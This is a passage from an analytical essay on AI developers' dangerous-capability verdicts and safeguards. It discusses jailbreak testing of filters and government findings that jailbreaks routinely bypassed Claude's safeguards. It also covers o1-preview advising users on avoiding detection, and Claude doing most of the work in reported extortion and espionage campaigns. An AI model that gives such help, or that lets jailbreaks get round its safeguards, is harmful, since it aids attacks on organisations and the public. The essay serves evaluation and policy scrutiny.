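At the end of August, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticized the companies' verdicts in the spring, wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a developer can show either that a system lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. The companies had relied on the first kind of argument until May. All four now relied on the second for their most powerful models, at least in biology.

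For the second kind of argument, the company has to show that users can't get dangerous help from the model it hosts, and that nobody can steal the weights and run a copy without the safeguards. A correct below-threshold verdict covers both problems, because a model that can't help users with a weapon can't help someone who steals it either.

Stein-Perlman thought the evidence on filters varied a lot. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had reasonable plans and decent evidence, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked. He doubted xAI's claims because Grok 4 still answered direct requests about making a nerve agent, although he allowed that the filters might be deliberately narrow.

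He was more pessimistic about theft. He thought models like these needed security that could keep out criminal groups, one level above what Google DeepMind had implemented. Anthropic claimed to meet that standard, but its claim did not cover threats from many of its own employees. He guessed that OpenAI was only slightly above Google's level and found xAI's claim to be secure against criminal groups very implausible. He expected most of the danger to come from later models, and treated the current safeguards mainly as a sign of whether the companies were honest and well prepared.

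Evidence about safeguards can fail in the same way as evidence about capabilities. If testers can't break a filter, either the filter is strong or they didn't try hard enough. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that would work on many dangerous questions. They and other testers found a small number of potentially effective ones, which Anthropic then fixed. Heidecke told Axios that 99% reliability would not be good enough and that such systems needed "near perfection", which no company had shown.

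By the time each of the three companies with formal thresholds said that a model might be dangerous, it had done much of the work on safeguards, so the admission would no longer delay a release by much. Anthropic had been preparing ASL-3 since February, OpenAI had tried out its safeguards on o3, and Google DeepMind already had the security that its framework recommended for the critical level. A cynical reading is that the companies waited until this point to admit the risk. A kinder one is that they saw the risk coming and prepared for it, following their policies. ChatGPT agent fits both readings, because its standard scores had hardly moved. Opus 4 gives the kinder reading more support, because its results were higher than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

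### The later change in cyber

OpenAI continued to rate its models below High for cyber risk for another seven months. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 and again failed on both simulated networks unless it was given code that did part of the work. OpenAI also replaced its capture-the-flag challenges with a harder set, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. The harder set probably explains why GPT-5 later scored so far below o3.

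In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) set out a clearer way to reach a verdict. The company had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required the ability to discover advanced exploits, to automate an attack from start to finish, and to work consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It tested the first skill with professional capture-the-flag challenges, the second with the simulated networks, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications.

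OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If that is right, a model that falls short on any one of them is below High. The o3 card had no rule of this kind. It was still unclear what OpenAI would conclude about a model that passed all three. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, did not reach High, and neither did its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Both times, OpenAI said it expected models to cross the threshold soon.

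GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, called the pass marks "canary thresholds". OpenAI repeated that passing them was not sufficient for a High rating and that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. It rated the model High anyway because it could not rule the capability out. If OpenAI had presumed the model safe until tests showed otherwise, the same results would have supported another below-threshold verdict.

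The model differed only slightly from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It matched that model on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was the test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap is about 3 successes in 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance. Any threshold will sometimes separate two nearly identical models, but if CVE-Bench decided the classification, GPT-5.2-Codex was below High by a margin too small for the test to measure reliably.

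OpenAI also scored CVE-Bench differently from its earlier practice. It had counted a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, but for CVE-Bench it used the average success rate for a single attempt. OpenAI had a good reason to use this stricter measure, since an attacker who has to try many times is easier to catch.

All three tests were still easier than a real attack on a well-defended target. The simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt the model and contained less irrelevant material than a real network. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed to solve some of the scenarios. In 2025, OpenAI had cited limitations like these to argue that high scores did not show dangerous capability. Now it cited them as reasons for uncertainty and applied the safeguards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, left out this uncertainty when he announced the model on X, calling it "our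 first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

Cyber safeguards had to work differently from those in biology, because defenders need the same skills as attackers in their daily work. OpenAI combined monitoring with a programme that gave vetted users access to the more advanced capabilities. It soon extended the High safeguards beyond its programming models, and described GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model to have them.

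Testers could no longer count on models failing, and later in 2026 they began to see models succeed. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that had tested o1 and o3, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network, which no model had done before.

In April 2025, OpenAI could point out that o3 had failed to break into a small network with deliberate weaknesses, even when given hints. Anthropic could not have made the same argument for Mythos Preview, although success on such a network does not show that the model could break into a company with an alert security team.

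## Do later tests and real misuse suggest the verdicts were right?

A below-threshold verdict can be true even if the developer did not have good enough evidence for it, and careful tests can also miss a capability that the model has. Later evidence can help show whether a verdict was true. It has little bearing on whether the developer was justified in reaching it, unless it concerns something the developer knew or could have found out at the time.

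In later biology studies from outside the three companies, novices with AI did far better on written tests but hardly any better in a laboratory.

### High scores on paper

SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, the same month OpenAI released o3. The questions cover practical problems in virology experiments, and the designers tried to choose ones whose answers nobody could find online. In the standard format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true one. Ho and Berg noted that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and, according to METR (2026), outperformed 94% of the experts.

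This result is most relevant to OpenAI's verdict that o3 was below High. Given the result, it is hard to argue that o3 knew too little virology to advise a beginner. But experts wrote the questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to use the answer.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem by testing people instead of models. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and let some participants use AI. The available models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which their developers had judged to be below their biological risk thresholds. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, slightly above the experts' 22.2%.

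Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. Only ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it.

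The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result with a task closer to laboratory work, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute asked non-experts to write a procedure for producing a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The same report dates some results that bear on the earliest verdicts, but does not name the models. In mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, the institute tested the first model to beat human experts on its written troubleshooting questions. In late 2024 it first saw models write feasible procedures, and it later confirmed in a laboratory that some of the procedures worked. Both findings are evidence against OpenAI's claim that models could not replace laboratory skill. However, until mid-2025 the models' advice was far worse than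 a PhD student's when the questions included pictures, as a confused beginner's might, which supports the claim.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on novices comes from a trial by the research organisation Active Site, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One of the paper's senior authors, Luca Righetti, had criticised OpenAI's evidence for o1-preview.

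Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The first task was measuring liquids accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring genetic material. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use AI or a group that could not. The group without AI could search the internet and watch videos, but software blocked access to AI. The staff who marked the results did not know which group each participant was in.

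The AI group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. At the start, these included o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5, the Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which their developers had judged to be below their biological risk thresholds. They also included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had stopped ruling out dangerous capability a month earlier.

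| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

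The AI group did no better on the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance. AI seemed to help with only one task, growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference in success was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

The trial supports the verdicts but does not prove them. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

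Both upper limits in the table are 2.62, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in a real-world trial. If 2.8 was a sensible limit and the trial was a fair imitation of a real attempt, even the best models of mid-2025 were probably below the threshold.

The second condition is doubtful. Participants had only 156 hours, but they also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to join the steps into one project, so it is unclear in which direction the study erred. The participants were fairly similar to the people described in OpenAI's definition of High. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

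*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. It suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices because they can ask better questions. Hong and colleagues found no such difference in the cell-growing task, but their comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

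Two smaller pieces of laboratory evidence add little. The Los Alamos pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, is the only one that used o1. Its ten or so participants did somewhat better with AI, but the difference was not significant. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and does not say how novices did without AI. The heavier users may just have been more determined, and in the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful.

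### How both results can be true

Part of the explanation is how much help the control group could find without AI. The virology test consists of questions that an internet search is unlikely to answer. Guessing true or false for each of five statements gets all five right one time in 32, or about 3%. Novices without AI scored 5.1%, so the internet had barely helped them, and almost any good advice would have produced a large ratio. The laboratory tasks, by contrast, were standard ones with plenty of free teaching material, and both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

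One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks supports this explanation. In a long virology exercise, everyone received the most important scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the scores are not very reliable, but it makes sense that AI adds less once someone has the right document.

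People can also fail to benefit from the correct answers a model is able to give. On most of the written tests, the best model alone outscored novices who could use several models. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. Novices sometimes ignored correct answers and could not always tell which answers were wrong.

Mistakes mattered more in the laboratory. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals, the models often gave them wrong answers. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but it asked for the right ones about as often as the other group. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the organisers tracked, and the exception was finishing the DNA assembly. That gives some retrospective support to Cloning Scenarios, the DNA test on which o1-preview had clearly done worse than experts. Righetti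 had reasonably objected that a model could fail this test and still coach people well, but in this trial the models' weakness at a similar skill did seem to hold novices back.

When nearly everyone gets stuck before the end, a modest advantage at most stages may help people get further without much increasing how many finish. More of the same people might have finished with a longer trial, better training in using AI, or a model that made fewer mistakes with DNA, so the low completion rate is weak evidence about later models.

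It is also uncertain how much an improvement in laboratory skill would change the risk of a pandemic. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgment, but it suggests that they expected other obstacles to limit much of the effect.

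### The argument that older models were already dangerous

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right, nearly every verdict in biology was false. They argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They report that three models from 2024, GPT-4o, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1, all gave them accurate guidance in conversations about producing a known virus from synthetic DNA.

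OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN risk, and Anthropic had released the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet under ASL-2. If models of that generation were over the threshold, their stronger successors almost certainly were too.

Brent and McKelvey support their argument with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult practical work, but he managed without AI, so it does not show that AI makes the difference. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to working with living cells.

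The Active Site trial supports part of their view. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was therefore a smaller barrier there than many had assumed. But very few people completed the whole sequence, even with models newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey used. Testing whether a model can guide a novice requires watching novices try, because accurate guidance in a conversation led by experts is evidence only of what information the model can provide.

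Amazon, itself a developer, later tested its own unreleased model in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it. For every kind of weapon tested, the model sometimes gave instructions that graders rated as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons. Expert-level answers therefore did not reliably produce better plans for biological attacks, even on paper. The radiological result is awkward for OpenAI, which had moved radiological threats out of its main tracked categories in April 2025, although it does not show that OpenAI's models gave similar help.

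### Government tests of hacking ability

The American and British institutes published cyber tests of two models from late 2024. OpenAI had rated o1 Low, and the institutes' results support its judgment that o1 was far below High. In the American institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges when given ten attempts at each. The best of the other models solved 35%. But o1 failed every attempt at the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

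UK AISI tested o1 on 47 challenges, sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them. US AISI and UK AISI report that o1 solved 79% of those suitable for someone with technical skills but no background in security. It did much worse on challenges that required one to three years of professional experience. It completed no tasks at that level or above that involved planning and carrying out a longer attack.

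The exact numbers are uncertain, since the report gives o1's score at the one-to-three-year level as 46% in the summary and 36% in the results. The institutes had also fixed problems with how o1 used tools, and they warned that a version better suited to tools might do better. Neither the higher score nor that possible improvement would bring o1 close to being able to attack a well-defended target alone.

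The tests provide less evidence about how much o1 could help a person. The British institute had found that o1-preview could warn users when an approach might set off a victim's alarms and advise them on how to avoid this. It expected that o1 could do the same. OpenAI later cited the difficulty of avoiding detection as one reason real attacks are harder than hacking challenges.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not include the institutes' results. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had published some results for its predecessor in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. That model solved 32.5% of the same 40 public challenges, slightly less than the best model it was compared with. In biology, it scored well below human experts on most question sets, though it sometimes beat them when US AISI gave it specialised software. Both institutes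 also found that jailbreaks could routinely get past its safeguards, so Anthropic's case for releasing such a model depended heavily on the model being unable to do serious harm.

Later results from UK AISI suggest that complete cyberattacks remained difficult for models for much of 2025. By the end of the year, the best models completed about half of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, and one was the first to complete an expert-level task. UK AISI also published results for the first three stages of a nine-stage simulated network. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. These results are consistent with OpenAI's verdict that o3, which had failed on OpenAI's own simulated networks, was below the High threshold.

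The institute also found that two weeks of improving the software around one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. An underestimate of that size would not have changed the verdict on o1.

### Claude in real attacks

In its report on o1, the American institute said that observing how people misuse released models would give stronger evidence of their real-world impact than testing them before release. Anthropic published two prominent accounts of such misuse in 2025.

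In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Anthropic said that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

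Anthropic named the product but not the version of Claude. The second operation took place in September, so the attackers probably used one of the Claude 4 models. Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections by then, but these covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking.

These attacks do not show that a cyber verdict on Claude was false, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The software that had helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet break into large simulated networks worked only on those networks, but the attacks show that by September real attackers had overcome that obstacle by building software around Claude that worked on real targets.

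The November account also helps illustrate Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which until September 2025 was a tenfold cut in the resources needed for a high-impact attack. If Claude reduced those resources in proportion to the work it did, Anthropic's estimate of its share of the work would mean a fivefold to tenfold cut, near the threshold. But the savings may not have been proportional, and a model can save effort on an operation that still mostly fails. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Both accounts also come from Anthropic, which could see what Claude had done much better than outsiders could.

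The attackers in both cases used Claude, so their success is not direct evidence about o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it does weaken OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's argument that their models were below the cyber risk threshold because they failed to complete attacks by themselves. In the spying campaign, a model that needed occasional human direction still did most of the work.

### What the developers could have known

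The laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025, after the verdicts on all the models initially available in it, so its results cannot have justified those verdicts. OpenAI's claim in September 2024 that novices lacked essential laboratory skills now looks more accurate than its critics might have expected, at least for the whole sequence of tasks. But Righetti, who later helped to run the trial, had argued that OpenAI's three multiple-choice tests could not establish whether o1-preview was below High, and the trial does not make those tests more informative.

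OpenAI had other reasons to think its early models were safe. In a RAND trial that used models from the summer of 2023, teams with AI did not produce significantly more viable plans for a biological attack than teams with only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) concluded from the available evidence that information from current models did not meaningfully increase the risk. The evidence made a below-threshold verdict on o1 a reasonable guess, but it did not rule out the capability, because much of it came from older models and some studies were too small to detect a moderate effect.

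The case for relying on such general evidence weakened quickly. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that rapid progress on tests was making it harder to rule out large-scale risks from near-future models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a month later, and o3 three months later. By then a developer needed evidence about its own newest model, but OpenAI published less of it for o3 than it had before.

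Developers may also have known more than they published. The two government institutes shared their initial findings on o1 with OpenAI before the model's release, but the British institute did not publish its biological results. If those results resembled the trends the institute described a year later, OpenAI had warnings that the public did not. If they were reassuring, OpenAI's verdict was better justified than it appeared. The trial results do not indicate which is more likely.

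The same reasoning applies to the developers' more cautious decisions. Before Active Site's results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as a surprise to many experts. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore read the evidence reasonably when they added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, even if neither model would have helped novices much.

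OpenAI's cyber verdict on o1 was well supported at the time, because the model had clearly failed on hard challenges in the government's tests. Anthropic gave no such verdict. The later attacks strengthen the case that Anthropic already had reason to define a cyber threshold after its February 2025 simulations, but they don't show that it misjudged Claude's test scores.
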